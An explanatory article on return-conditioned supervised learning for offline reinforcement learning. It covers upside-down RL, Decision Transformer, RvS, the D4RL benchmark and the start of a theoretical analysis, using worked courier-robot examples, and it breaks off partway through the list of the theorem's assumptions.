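# Return-Conditioned Supervised Learning: Decision Transformer, Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning and Their Limits

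## What does a reader need to know about reinforcement learning first?

Return-conditioned supervised learning (RCSL) is a family of methods for learning to make decisions from recorded experience. A model, usually a neural network, learns to predict the action in a recording from the situation at that moment and the total reward that followed. At test time, the user asks for a high total and carries out the actions the model predicts. The best-known versions are upside-down reinforcement learning, from 2019, and Decision Transformer, from 2021. Both turn a reinforcement learning problem into supervised learning, which means fitting a model to pairs of inputs and known outputs. To judge the benefits and drawbacks of this approach, a reader needs the standard vocabulary of reinforcement learning and some knowledge of competing methods.

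### The basic vocabulary

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn to collect as much reward as possible over a series of decisions. For example, a courier robot might have to carry a parcel from a depot to a customer. Two roads lead from the depot to a junction, where the robot can cross a bridge, follow a detour or drive through a stream. The *state* is the robot's current location, and the *action* is the route it takes next. After each action, the robot receives a *reward*, which is a single number. Driving loses points because it uses battery, a delivery earns points, and a breakdown in the stream loses many points.

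| State | Action | What follows | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Long road | Junction | −4 |
| Depot | Short road | Junction | −1 |
| Junction | Bridge | Delivery, end | 9 |
| Junction | Detour | Delivery, end | 4 |
| Junction | Stream | Breakdown, end | −10 |

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each available action in each state. "Short road, then bridge" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin at every fork. One run from start to end is an episode, and the record of its states, actions and rewards is a *trajectory*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in a trajectory, and the *return-to-go* is the sum from a given step to the end. If the robot takes the long road and then the bridge, the rewards are −4 and 9, so the return is 5. The return-to-go is 5 at the depot and 9 at the junction.

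The courier's reward is *dense*, because every step has one. With a *sparse* reward the robot would get nothing until the parcel arrived.

Such a problem is called a *Markov decision process*. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it by its states, its actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, the distribution of starting states, the reward function and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so at the junction it doesn't matter which road the robot took to get there. Every action in the courier example has one certain outcome, but in general the next state may depend on chance. The discount factor shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, the 9 points at the bridge would count as 8.1 from the depot. The example uses γ = 1, so the return is the plain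 sum of the rewards. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which here is to take the short road and then the bridge, for a return of 8.

### Learning from a fixed log

In ordinary reinforcement learning, which is *online*, the agent tries an action, observes the reward and adjusts. In *offline reinforcement learning*, the algorithm learns from a fixed dataset and doesn't interact with the environment during training. Levine and colleagues give medical treatment as an example. Letting a half-trained policy treat patients would be dangerous, but hospitals have records of what physicians did and how their patients fared.

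The *behaviour policy* is the policy that produced the dataset. It is often a mixture of several policies, and often nobody knows it exactly. Suppose the courier's log holds 100 deliveries by two human operators. The first operator made 60 of them, always by the long road and the bridge, for a return of 5 each. The second made 40, always by the short road and the detour, for a return of 3 each. Neither operator tried the stream.

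Because of the operators' habits, the log contains no evidence about the stream, good or bad, and no algorithm can supply it. Levine and colleagues therefore set this problem aside and assume that the data cover the rewarding parts of the environment well enough. Even then, the best policy combines the second operator's road with the first operator's bridge, which no delivery in the log did. To find it, an algorithm has to answer a "what if" question about behaviour that differs from the data. Most machine learning assumes instead that a model will meet the same distribution of cases in use as in training. A mismatch between the two is called *distributional shift*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) also distinguishes the policy that generated the log from the target policy being evaluated.

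### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to use a log is to copy it. *Behaviour cloning* trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the recorded action from the state, ignoring the rewards. A clone of the courier's log takes the long road 60% of the time and, at the junction, the bridge 60% of the time. Its expected reward is −2.8 on the first leg and 7 on the second, for a total of 4.2, which is also the average return in the log. The clone's choices depend only on the current state, so it mixes the two operators' habits. About a quarter of its runs combine the short road with the bridge and earn 8, while about another quarter combine the long road with the detour and earn 0.

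Cloning is therefore only as good as its data. *Filtered behaviour cloning* addresses this by cloning only the highest-return trajectories, and RCSL does so by giving the model the return as an extra input.

A policy cloned from good demonstrations can still make many mistakes. Levine and colleagues state a bound for a cloned policy that errs with probability ε per step on states like those in the data. Over an episode of H steps, the best possible guarantee on the expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε. If an expert can also label the states that the learned policy visits, the guarantee improves to Hε. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, H²ε is 100 mistakes, one for every step, while Hε is one mistake. The guarantees differ because one mistake can carry the policy into a state that no demonstrator visited, where the 1% error rate no longer holds and the policy may keep making mistakes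 until the episode ends. RCSL also trains only on logged states, so it can drift in the same way.

### Value-based learning and the Bellman backup

Value-based methods use the rewards to estimate how good each choice is. The value V(s) of a state is the expected return-to-go from that state under some policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return-to-go after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

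The usual way to compute them is the *Bellman backup*, the basic step of dynamic programming. It updates the value of an action from the reward just received and the estimated value of the next state:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is any action available in s′. If the next state is random, the backup averages over the possible next states.

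The calculation starts at the junction and considers only the actions in the log. The bridge and the detour both end the episode, so their values are their rewards, 9 and 4, and the junction takes the higher value, 9. Backing this value up to the depot gives −1 + 9 = 8 for the short road and −4 + 9 = 5 for the long road. The resulting policy takes the short road and the bridge for a return of 8, although no trajectory in the log returned more than 5. Combining parts of different trajectories in this way is called *stitching*. The backup can do this because the value of the junction does not depend on how the robot got there.

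If the formula used the average over the operators' choices instead of the maximum, the junction would be worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7, and the short road would be worth 6. This is the return the robot can expect from the short road if it keeps choosing at the junction as the operators did, which is less than it could achieve.

In large problems, a neural network replaces the table of Q-values, and training reduces the squared gap between the two sides of the formula on sampled transitions. When actions are continuous, such as the torques on a robot's joints, an algorithm can't find the maximum by checking every action. *Actor-critic* methods therefore train a second network, the actor, to output actions to which the first network assigns high values.

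### Why backups on fixed data overestimate

The junction has a third action, the stream. The log contains no example of it, but the network still outputs a value for it, extrapolated from other actions. Suppose that value is 15 when the true value is −10. The maximum at the junction is now 15 instead of 9, and the next backup sets the value of the short road to 14. The error now affects the estimates at the depot, and in a longer problem it would spread further with each round. The finished policy drives into the stream because that action has the highest estimated value at the junction.

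The bias is upward even if the network's errors are too low as often as they are too high, because taking the maximum selects the overestimates. If the network had valued the stream at −30, the error would have done no harm. An online learner would try the stream once, break down and correct the estimate, but an offline learner can't try it, so the error remains. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call such misjudgements of state-action pairs outside the dataset *extrapolation error*.

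Levine and colleagues show the effect by reproducing an experiment in which an actor-critic algorithm was trained on a fixed dataset for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. As training went on, the true return of its policy rose and then fell sharply. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, which suggests that the backups themselves caused it, even though it looks like overfitting.

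RCSL avoids the problem by doing no Bellman backups at all. Its usual value-based rivals keep the backups and control the unseen actions.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced *conservative Q-learning* (CQL), which adds a penalty to the training of the Q-values. The penalty lowers the values of actions that the current policy is most likely to choose and raises the values of actions in the data, so an inflated estimate for the stream would shrink. If the penalty is large enough and the data include every action, which is a simplifying assumption, the estimated value of the policy is with high probability no higher than its true value.

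*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL), from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021), never evaluates an action outside the dataset. It replaces the maximum with an upper *expectile* of the logged actions' values, which is an average that gives extra weight to the high ones. At the junction, the ordinary average is 7 and the expectile at level 0.9 is about 8.7. The expectile approaches 9 as the level approaches 1. IQL then trains the policy by behaviour cloning, with more weight on better-than-expected actions.

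Fujimoto and Gu's *TD3+BC* modifies TD3, an actor-critic algorithm for online learning. It trains the policy π to maximise λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)². The second term penalises distance from the logged action a, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The only other change is to rescale the state features to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes TD3+BC as a de-facto standard baseline.

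Too much caution can make the learned policy worse. Levine and colleagues point out that when the behaviour policy is poor, every policy close to it may be far worse than the best one the data could support. Cautious value estimates can also be too low, and Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, still treat this excessive pessimism as a problem to solve.

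### The D4RL benchmark

Most comparisons between these methods and RCSL use *D4RL*, a collection of tasks released by Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020). Each task pairs a fixed dataset for training with a simulator for testing the finished policy. The collection remains in use. Kim and Oh run their experiments on it, and *Minari* (2026), a public library of reinforcement learning data, hosts 31 D4RL datasets.

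The locomotion tasks use three simulated bodies, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and give dense rewards, mainly for moving forward. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a goal, with a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. In Kitchen, a robot arm has to bring household items into a target arrangement, for example with the microwave and a cabinet open, the kettle on the top burner and the light on. In Pen, a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom has to twirl a pen.

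| Dataset | Source of the data | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, medium | A policy whose training stopped early; 1 million steps | Improving on one mediocre policy |
| Locomotion, medium-replay | All experience from training up to the medium level; roughly 100,000 to 200,000 steps | Learning from many policies of uneven quality, with less data |
| Locomotion, medium-expert | Equal parts expert and mediocre data; 2 million steps | Using the good part of a mixture without copying the bad part |
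| AntMaze | A controller walking to various places, often other than the test goal | Stitching, with a sparse reward |
| Kitchen, complete | Human demonstrations of the whole task in order; 3,680 steps | Imitation from very little data |
| Kitchen, partial | Human demonstrations of assorted subtasks, some of which solve the task | Finding the useful trajectories |
| Kitchen, mixed | Human demonstrations, none of which solves the whole task | Stitching and generalising to new states |
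| Pen, human | 25 human demonstrations; 5,000 steps | Learning a difficult skill from few examples |
| Pen, cloned | Half demonstrations, half attempts by a policy that imitates them | Using extra data of lower quality |
| Pen, expert | A policy fine-tuned by reinforcement learning | Coping with a narrow range of expert behaviour |

AntMaze has three maze sizes. In its "diverse" datasets, the start and goal of each walk are random, while in its "play" datasets they come from a hand-picked list.

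Raw returns differ greatly in scale between tasks, so Fu and colleagues convert them to a *normalised score*:

normalised score = 100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score)

A policy that picks actions uniformly at random scores 0, and an expert scores 100. In the courier's world, random driving earns −1.5 on average and the best policy earns 8. The clone, with its expected return of 4.2, would score 100 × (4.2 + 1.5) / (8 + 1.5) = 60. A policy scores below 0 if it does worse than random and above 100 if it does better than the expert.

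A score of 100 means different things in different domains. For locomotion, it is the return of an agent trained online with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm. For Pen, it is the return of a policy trained first by cloning human demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning. For AntMaze and Kitchen, it is an estimate of the highest possible score, so an AntMaze score is close to the percentage of episodes that reach the goal. An average across domains therefore combines scores that are measured against different references.

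Reported scores also need careful reading for two reasons. Researchers can tune a method's settings by running it in the simulator, which a real offline user could not do. Fu and colleagues designated separate tasks for tuning and final scoring, but Fujimoto and Gu found no mention of such a split in the CQL paper. They also found that the performance of policies trained offline varied widely between test episodes, which average scores don't show.

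Fu and colleagues list randomness in the environment among the properties that D4RL does not explore in depth. An RCSL method's high score on D4RL is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on tasks where a high return may be due to luck.

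## How does conditioning on the return work?

Return-conditioned learning swaps the roles of the action and the return in a Q-function, so the return becomes an input and the action becomes the output. Schmidhuber (2019) proposed this swap in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* and named it *upside-down reinforcement learning*. The model receives the return as part of a *command*, which specifies a total reward and the number of steps in which to collect it.

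An old objection to this proposal is that supervised learning needs a correct output for every input, and rewards don't supply one. When the courier robot earns 4 points for the detour, those points measure how good the detour was, but don't reveal that the bridge would have been better. Andrew Barto and Thomas Dietterich considered in 2004 whether a reinforcement learning problem could be turned into a purely supervised one, and concluded, "In general, there is no way to do this." Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, quote this conclusion and avoid the problem by changing what the model has to learn. Although the detour is a poor way to maximise return, it is the right choice for a robot told to collect exactly 4 points, so every recording correctly demonstrates how to get the return it got. Labelling a recording afterwards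 with the goal it reached is called *hindsight relabelling*, which Srivastava and colleagues trace to work by Leslie Kaelbling in 1993.

For any two moments in a recording, the rewards and the number of steps between them form a command that the recorded actions fulfilled. Schmidhuber points out that a single run of 1,000 steps gives 500,500 training examples in this way (1,000 × 1,001 / 2). To teach a network to follow "get more than this much", he would label a recording with half, three quarters or seven eighths of the reward it collected, and switch on an extra input that means "more than". Another input could specify a place to reach. He needs no discount factor, since the command contains the time limit.

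### A table of commands

Srivastava and colleagues illustrate the idea with an environment of four states. From s₀, action a₁ earns 2 points and leads to s₁, while action a₂ earns 1 point and ends the episode in s₂. From s₁, the only action is a₃, which costs 1 point and ends the episode in s₃. Episodes start in s₀ or s₁, so only three different trajectories exist. Cutting them into all their segments gives a complete table of commands and actions:

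| State | Desired return | Steps allowed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 2 | 1 | a₁ |
| s₀ | 1 | 1 | a₂ |
| s₀ | 1 | 2 | a₁ |
| s₁ | −1 | 1 | a₃ |

The second and third rows show why the command includes a time limit. An agent in s₀ can get 1 point in one step with a₂, or in two steps with a₁ followed by a₃ (2 − 1 = 1). Without the time limit, both a₁ and a₂ would fit the command.

Srivastava and colleagues call the function behind such a table the *behaviour function*, B. With a finite number of states and actions, counting is enough to estimate it:

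B(a | s, d_r, d_h) = N_a(s, d_r, d_h) / N(s, d_r, d_h)

Here d_r is the desired return and d_h is the desired number of steps, or horizon. N is the number of segments in the data that start in state s, last d_h steps and have a total reward of d_r. N_a is the number of those segments that begin with action a. In general, the result is a probability for each action. If a₂ earned 2 points instead of 1, the command "2 points in one step" would match one segment beginning with a₁ and one beginning with a₂, so each action would have probability 1/2.

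In the courier's log, the command "5 points in two steps" at the depot matches 60 segments, all of which begin with the long road, so the long road gets a probability of 1. The command "8 points in two steps" matches no segment, so the estimate is 0/0. In an environment with continuous states, nearly every command would have this problem, because the agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice.

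A neural network replaces the counts. Training minimises the loss

L(θ) = − Σ log B_θ(a | s, d_r, d_h)

where θ stands for the weights of the network, and the sum runs over segments of the data, each with its first state s, first action a, total reward d_r and length d_h. The loss is small when the network gives a high probability to the actions in the data. Where a command has many matching segments, the minimum is at the same frequencies that counting would give. Elsewhere the network has to generalise. Srivastava and colleagues compare this to hitting a ball: after a few attempts, an agent should be able to work out that a faster ball takes a harder hit. But the loss covers only returns that are in the data, so it places no direct constraint on the action for a return of 8.

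Continuous actions raise a further difficulty, because the designer has to choose the shape of the distribution that the network outputs. Schmidhuber gives the example of a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left (action 0.0) or on the right (action 1.0) and has earned 10 points equally often each way. If the network outputs the average of the actions that earned 10 points, it will output 0.5 for the command "10 points", and the robot will drive into the obstacle.

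### Learning from its own attempts

Srivastava and colleagues train online, so the agent must generate its own training data and improve on it. The numbers below are their settings for LunarLander, a simple simulation in which the agent lands a spacecraft by firing its engines.

1. The agent plays 50 episodes with random actions and stores them in a buffer.
2. The network trains on the buffer for 150 updates, each on 768 examples. For each example, the program picks a random step from a random episode, works out the return-to-go and the number of steps remaining, and uses the recorded action as the correct output.
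3. The program chooses new commands from the 100 best episodes in the buffer. The desired horizon is their mean length. The desired return is a random number between their mean return M and M + S, where S is the standard deviation of their returns.
4. The agent plays 20 episodes with these commands. After every step, the program subtracts the reward from the desired return and 1 from the desired horizon.
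5. The new episodes go into the buffer, which keeps only the best 600, and the loop returns to step 2.

Suppose the 100 best episodes have a mean return of 150 and a standard deviation of 30. The target returns in new commands are then between 150 and 180. If the agent is commanded to earn 170 points in 300 steps and its first reward is −2, its next command is to earn 172 points in 299 steps.

The second step uses only segments that run to the end of an episode. This discards most of Schmidhuber's half million examples, but the rest match how the agent will be used, which is to collect as much reward as possible over a whole episode.

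Nothing in the loss favors high returns, so improvement has to come from the buffer, which drops the worst episodes, and from the commands, which are set slightly above the returns the agent usually gets. Because the agent samples its actions at random from the network's output, some episodes turn out better than the previous ones. These episodes enter the buffer and raise M, which raises the next commands. Srivastava and colleagues warn that learning can slow down or stall if the commands don't lead to experience that differs meaningfully from what is already in the buffer. They evaluate the agent by asking for M, assuming that it can repeat returns it has reached before, but note that this assumption fails when the environment is very random.

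They also had trouble getting the network to use the command at all. When they simply appended the command to the state, results varied widely from run to run. Early in training, the episodes resemble one another, and a network can reduce its loss while giving the command almost no weight. One of their remedies is a *gated* layer:

y = f(Vo + q) · σ(Uc + p)

The first factor computes features from the observation o, and the second uses the command c to compute a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. U, V, p and q are learned weights, f is a standard non-linear function, and σ maps its input to the range from 0 to 1. The layer multiplies the two factors, so the command scales every feature, and the network can't easily bypass the command.

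### The first experiments

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, with 20 training runs per task. On the two tasks with discrete actions, they compared it with DQN, which learns Q-values, and A2C, an actor-critic method. On the two with continuous actions, they compared it with DDPG, another actor-critic method, and with TRPO and PPO, which improve a policy by following an estimated gradient of its return.

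| Task | Return that counts as solved | Result of upside-down reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander: land a spacecraft | 200 | Solved; level with DQN, behind A2C |
| TakeCover: dodge fireballs in a video game | 750 | Clearly ahead of DQN and A2C |
| Swimmer: propel a three-link robot through fluid | 360 | Ahead of TRPO and PPO, level with DDPG |
| InvertedDoublePendulum: balance a two-link pole on a cart | 9,100 | Slower than its rivals; most runs reached the maximum of about 9,300, but some failed |

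The paper describes these tasks as solved problems and the rival methods as predecessors of the state of the art. The comparison is therefore best read as a test of whether supervised learning alone can produce a competent agent, and on these tasks it mostly could.

The method's advantage was larger when rewards came late. Srivastava and colleagues modified the environments to give the whole return at the last step. In the courier's world, a delivery over the long road and the bridge would then earn rewards of 0 and 5 instead of −4 and 9. The return-to-go at the depot is still 5, so the training label there doesn't change. A method built on Bellman backups has to propagate the final reward back from the end of the episode, which in LunarLander means far more than two steps.

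In these versions, the rival methods became unstable, learned very slowly or failed. The only one that did well on LunarLander with delayed rewards was A2C with a setting that looks 20 steps ahead, and few of the configurations tried for it worked. Upside-down reinforcement learning kept most of its performance and even improved on the pendulum task. The LunarLander result is the most convincing because every algorithm was retuned for it. On the other tasks, all algorithms kept the settings chosen for ordinary rewards, which may have hurt some more than others.

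A final experiment tested whether the agents had learned to follow commands or had just learned one good policy. A trained LunarLander agent was given a range of desired returns, and the returns it obtained were averaged over 100 episodes for each. The correlation between desired and obtained returns was about 0.98, although most episodes late in training had returns close to the maximum. However, two agents trained with delayed rewards and differing only in their random seed responded differently to commands. One followed its commands closely, while the other obtained returns above 200 for most of them and lower returns only when the desired return was very low.

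### Reward-conditioned policies

At about the same time, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, developed a very similar algorithm from a different starting point. They asked which distribution over trajectories τ and returns Z has the highest expected return while staying within a fixed distance of the distribution in the data. The answer is

p*(τ, Z) ∝ p_data(τ, Z) · exp(Z/β)

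where a smaller β allows a larger departure from the data. This splits into two parts:

p*(τ | Z) ∝ p_data(τ | Z)

p*(Z) ∝ p_data(Z) · exp(Z/β)

Under the first part, the policy should imitate the data as they are for any given return, which is ordinary supervised learning with the return as an input. Under the second, the targets should shift towards high returns. For the courier's log and β = 2, the formula raises the share of the target 5 from 60% to about 80% and lowers the share of the target 3. It gives no weight to a target of 8, because no delivery in the log returned 8. In practice, Kumar and colleagues approximate the distribution of targets with a normal distribution, which extends beyond the best return in the data.

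*Reward-Conditioned Policies* (RCP) tested two versions. RCP-R conditions on the return-to-go. RCP-A conditions on the *advantage*, which is the return-to-go minus the estimated value of the state. At the junction, the average return-to-go in the log is 7, so the advantage is +2 for the bridge and −3 for the detour. To estimate the state's value, RCP-A has to learn a value function, one of the components upside-down learning was meant to remove.

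Srivastava and colleagues found an inconsistency in RCP-R. It trains on the return-to-go, which changes at every step, but holds the target fixed for the whole episode when it acts. In the courier example, a robot with a target of 5 correctly takes the long road and receives a reward of −4. At the junction, the log contains returns-to-go of 9 for the bridge and 4 for the detour. A fixed target of 5 is closer to 4, so a network that goes by the nearest label will choose the detour, and the run will return 0. If the program first subtracts the reward from the target, the target at the junction is 5 − (−4) = 9, and the robot takes the bridge.

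RCP-A did much better than RCP-R on all four of Kumar and colleagues' online tasks, but still trailed the best algorithms of the time. On LunarLander it scored 238, against about 150 in the first published results for upside-down reinforcement learning. Srivastava and colleagues, whose later version also passed 200, caution that small differences in code and evaluation make such comparisons unreliable.

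Kumar and colleagues also trained both versions offline, on fixed datasets from a half-trained policy. RCP-A did better than that policy, while RCP-R, which uses only the return, did about as well as behaviour cloning. So in 2019 the evidence that plain return conditioning could improve on a fixed dataset was weak.

The names in this field are easy to confuse. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) classifies all three 2019 papers as upside-down reinforcement learning. Despite the similar name, the method in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) is not a form of RCSL, because it gives the agent a description of the reward function as an input.

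### Decision Transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied return conditioning to offline data with a much more powerful model. A *transformer* is the type of neural network behind modern language models. It processes a sequence of *tokens*, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. Decision Transformer uses the GPT version of this architecture, and its tokens are the parts of a trajectory:

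R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, R̂₃, s₃, a₃, …

R̂ₜ is the return-to-go at step t. Chen and colleagues use it instead of the reward because the model has to choose an action based on what should happen later, and past rewards don't contain that information. The sequence has no separate token for the desired number of steps.

The model processes the last K steps as 3K tokens. For the D4RL locomotion tasks K is 20, which gives up to 60 tokens. A return is a single number, while a state may be a list of joint angles or an image, so separate learned layers for returns, states and actions convert them into vectors of equal length. The model then adds a vector that encodes the time step, which is the same for all three tokens of a step.

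Inside the transformer, *attention* combines information from different tokens. Each layer computes three vectors for every token: a query q, a key k and a value v, which has nothing to do with the value of a state. The output at position i is a weighted average of the value vectors:

zᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

A token gets a larger weight when the dot product qᵢ · kⱼ of the query and its key is larger. If the products for two tokens are 2 and 0, their softmax weights are 0.88 and 0.12. A token from many steps earlier can also get a large weight, so the model can connect an action directly with a much earlier event.

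Both sums run only over positions up to i. This restriction, called *causal masking*, prevents a token from using anything that comes after it. The model predicts the action aₜ at the position of the state sₜ, where it has access to R̂ₜ, sₜ and everything earlier in the context. Because the mask hides the next token, aₜ, the model can train on all K actions of a sequence at once without copying the correct answers.

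For continuous actions, the loss is the mean squared error

L = (1/K) Σₜ (aₜ − âₜ)²

where âₜ is the predicted action. For discrete actions, the loss is the cross-entropy, the same kind of loss as in upside-down learning. Chen and colleagues found no benefit in also training the model to predict states and returns. By the standards of language models, theirs is tiny: for the locomotion tasks it has three layers with one attention head each, and it trains for 100,000 steps.

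At test time, the user supplies a target return and the environment supplies the first state. The model outputs an action, the environment returns a reward and a new state, and the program subtracts the reward from the target. This repeats until the episode ends. For a trace with three steps, suppose the courier also has to drive home after each delivery, at a cost of 2 points. The first operator's deliveries now return −4 + 9 − 2 = 3, and the second operator's return −1 + 4 − 2 = 1. The user asks for 3:

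| Step | Input tokens | Predicted action | Reward | Next target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, depot | Long road | −4 | 3 − (−4) = 7 |
| 2 | 3, depot, long road, 7, junction | Bridge | 9 | 7 − 9 = −2 |
| 3 | 3, depot, long road, 7, junction, bridge, −2, customer | Road home | −2 | −2 − (−2) = 0 |

The target ends at 0, so the run earned exactly the return the user asked for. With K = 2, the first three tokens would have dropped out of the context by the third step.

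In this trace, every target matches a return-to-go in the data because the environment behaves as it did in the log. If a strong headwind on the bridge cut the reward from 9 to 6, the target at the customer would be 1, but every recorded return-to-go there is −2, so the model would have to extrapolate. The user must also choose the first target. Chen and colleagues set it by hand for each task, mostly at expert level.

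The context mattered in their experiments on Atari video games. With K = 1, the score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong, on a scale where a professional player scores 100. The difference was small only on Qbert. The drop was surprising because the current state (here a stack of recent video frames) is normally thought to be enough to choose an action. Chen and colleagues suggest that the earlier steps reveal which of the policies in the mixed data produced them, which makes the next action easier to predict. They consider reward-conditioned policies the closest earlier method to Decision Transformer with K = 1.

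Decision Transformer performed about as well as conservative Q-learning on D4RL and Atari. Chen and colleagues conjecture that it does not need that method's penalty on unseen actions because it never maximises a learned estimate of value.

### The same idea in a plain network

It was unclear at this point whether the improvement since 2019 came from the transformer. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, tested this by returning to a plain network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each, which takes only the current state and a description of the desired outcome. RvS stands for reinforcement learning via supervised learning. The policy π maximises

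Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, ω)

over all the steps in the data, where ω is an outcome that followed step t in the same trajectory.

In the version called RvS-R, the outcome is the average future reward:

ω = (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_H) / (H − t + 1)

Emmons and colleagues found it important to set H to the maximum episode length, even for trajectories that end early, and to count the missing steps as zero reward. Suppose a hopping robot earns 3 points per step but falls after 100 of 1,000 possible steps. Its average reward over the steps it completed is 3, the same as for a robot that hops to the end. Its average over all 1,000 steps is 0.3, so the label reflects the fall.

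In RvS-G, the outcome is a goal, which is a state picked at random from those the agent visited later in the trajectory. At test time, the user enters the state the agent should reach, such as a location in AntMaze or, in Kitchen, a scene in which every subtask is complete. This gives the network more information than a single number does, but the user has to know what the reward is for. Goals also don't suit every task. RvS-G wasn't tested on the locomotion tasks because there seemed to be no clear way to express performance there as a goal.

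Across their benchmarks, at least one of the two versions performed about as well as the best earlier methods, including Decision Transformer. Return conditioning therefore doesn't require a transformer, although the Atari result suggests that a longer context helps on some tasks.

Emmons and colleagues appended the outcome to the state, which had worked badly for both groups in 2019. They attribute their success to a careful choice of network size and regularisation (techniques that keep a network from fitting its data too closely). A return-conditioned network needs more capacity than an ordinary policy because it has to represent both good and bad behaviour. Another possible reason is that an offline dataset is varied from the start. An online agent begins with uniformly poor episodes, and a network trained on them can learn to ignore the command. No experiment in these papers separates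 the two explanations.

The shape of the output distribution also mattered. On a set of goal-reaching tasks, Emmons and colleagues divided the range of actions into discrete options and had the network assign each a probability. This worked as well as or better than a normal distribution, which has only one peak, as one would expect from Schmidhuber's obstacle example.

On the Kitchen datasets, networks that predicted the recorded actions with nearly identical held-out losses differed in their returns by a factor of up to 1.4. A developer therefore could not rely on held-out loss to choose the settings, as is possible in most supervised problems. This hoped-for benefit of supervised learning would have been especially useful offline, where trial runs may not be an option.

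### Trajectory Transformer plans instead

*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) appeared in the same month as Decision Transformer and introduced the Trajectory Transformer, which looks similar but uses the return differently. It also trains a GPT-style model on trajectories, but the model learns to predict everything in them, including the states and rewards, so it models the environment as well as the behaviour policy.

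Janner and colleagues divide each dimension of the states and actions into intervals and give each dimension its own token. The Swimmer robot has 8 state dimensions and 2 action dimensions, so with the reward and the return-to-go, each step takes 12 tokens, compared with 3 in Decision Transformer.

The method chooses actions by *beam search*, without a target return from the user. This procedure from language processing extends several candidate sequences in parallel and keeps only the best at each stage, here those with the highest sum of predicted rewards so far and predicted return-to-go. The agent carries out the first action of the winning sequence and then plans again from the new state. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also contrasts this search with the specified target return in Decision Transformer.

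Trajectory Transformer falls outside RCSL because it predicts and maximises the return instead of taking it as an input. Like RCSL, it stays close to the data, because it samples candidate actions from its learned model of the behaviour policy. Its estimates of the return-to-go also describe that policy, not the better one that planning produces. Janner and colleagues found these estimates good enough in many environments, but in the hardest tasks, such as those with sparse rewards, the search benefited from a value function learned by dynamic programming.

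## When is it guaranteed to find the best policy?

The 2019 and 2021 papers showed experimentally that asking for a high return can work, but they did not prove when it is guaranteed to. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derived sufficient conditions. They first analyzed an ideal learner, which has unlimited data and can represent any policy, and then accounted for the errors of a real one.

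### A reweighted behaviour policy

With unlimited data, the ideal learner reproduces the action frequencies that counting would give for each state s and return g. There are two ways to write the probability that the behaviour policy β takes action a in state s and then collects g. It is β(a | s) · P(g | s, a), and it is also P(g | s) · π(a | s, g), where π is the learned policy. Setting the two equal gives Bayes' rule:

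π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

The learned policy is therefore the behaviour policy with its action probabilities adjusted. Each action's probability rises or falls depending on whether the action makes the return g more or less likely than it usually is in that state. Both P terms are probabilities of g when the behaviour policy, not the best policy, chooses all later actions.

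Suppose a new courier log comes from a single operator who chooses independently at each fork, taking the long road with probability 0.6 and the bridge with probability 0.6.

| Route | Probability in the log | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Long road, bridge | 0.36 | 5 |
| Long road, detour | 0.24 | 0 |
| Short road, bridge | 0.24 | 8 |
| Short road, detour | 0.16 | 3 |

The user asks for a return of 8. In the log, trips take the short road from the depot with probability 0.4. Trips that start on it return 8 with probability 0.6, and all trips together return 8 with probability 0.24. Conditioning on a return of 8 therefore raises the probability of the short road to 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.24 = 1. The probability of the long road falls to 0 because it never leads to 8. After the reward of −1, the target becomes 9, and the same calculation at the junction gives the bridge a probability of 0.6 × 1 / 0.6 =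 1. The learned policy earns 8 on every trip, compared with an average return of 4.2 in the log.

The weights can also fall between 0 and 1. If the detour earned 6 points instead of 4, the short road and the detour together would also return 5, so a target of 5 would fit two routes. The long road would get a weight of 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.52 ≈ 0.69 and the short road 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.52 ≈ 0.31. The robot collects exactly 5 on either route, but its choice still tends to follow the operator's habits.

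### The guarantee with unlimited data

The main theorem applies to episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. The conditioning function f sets the target return in each state. Brandfonbrener and colleagues make three assumptions:

- Return coverage: from every starting state s₁, the behaviour policy collects the target f(s₁) with probability at least α.
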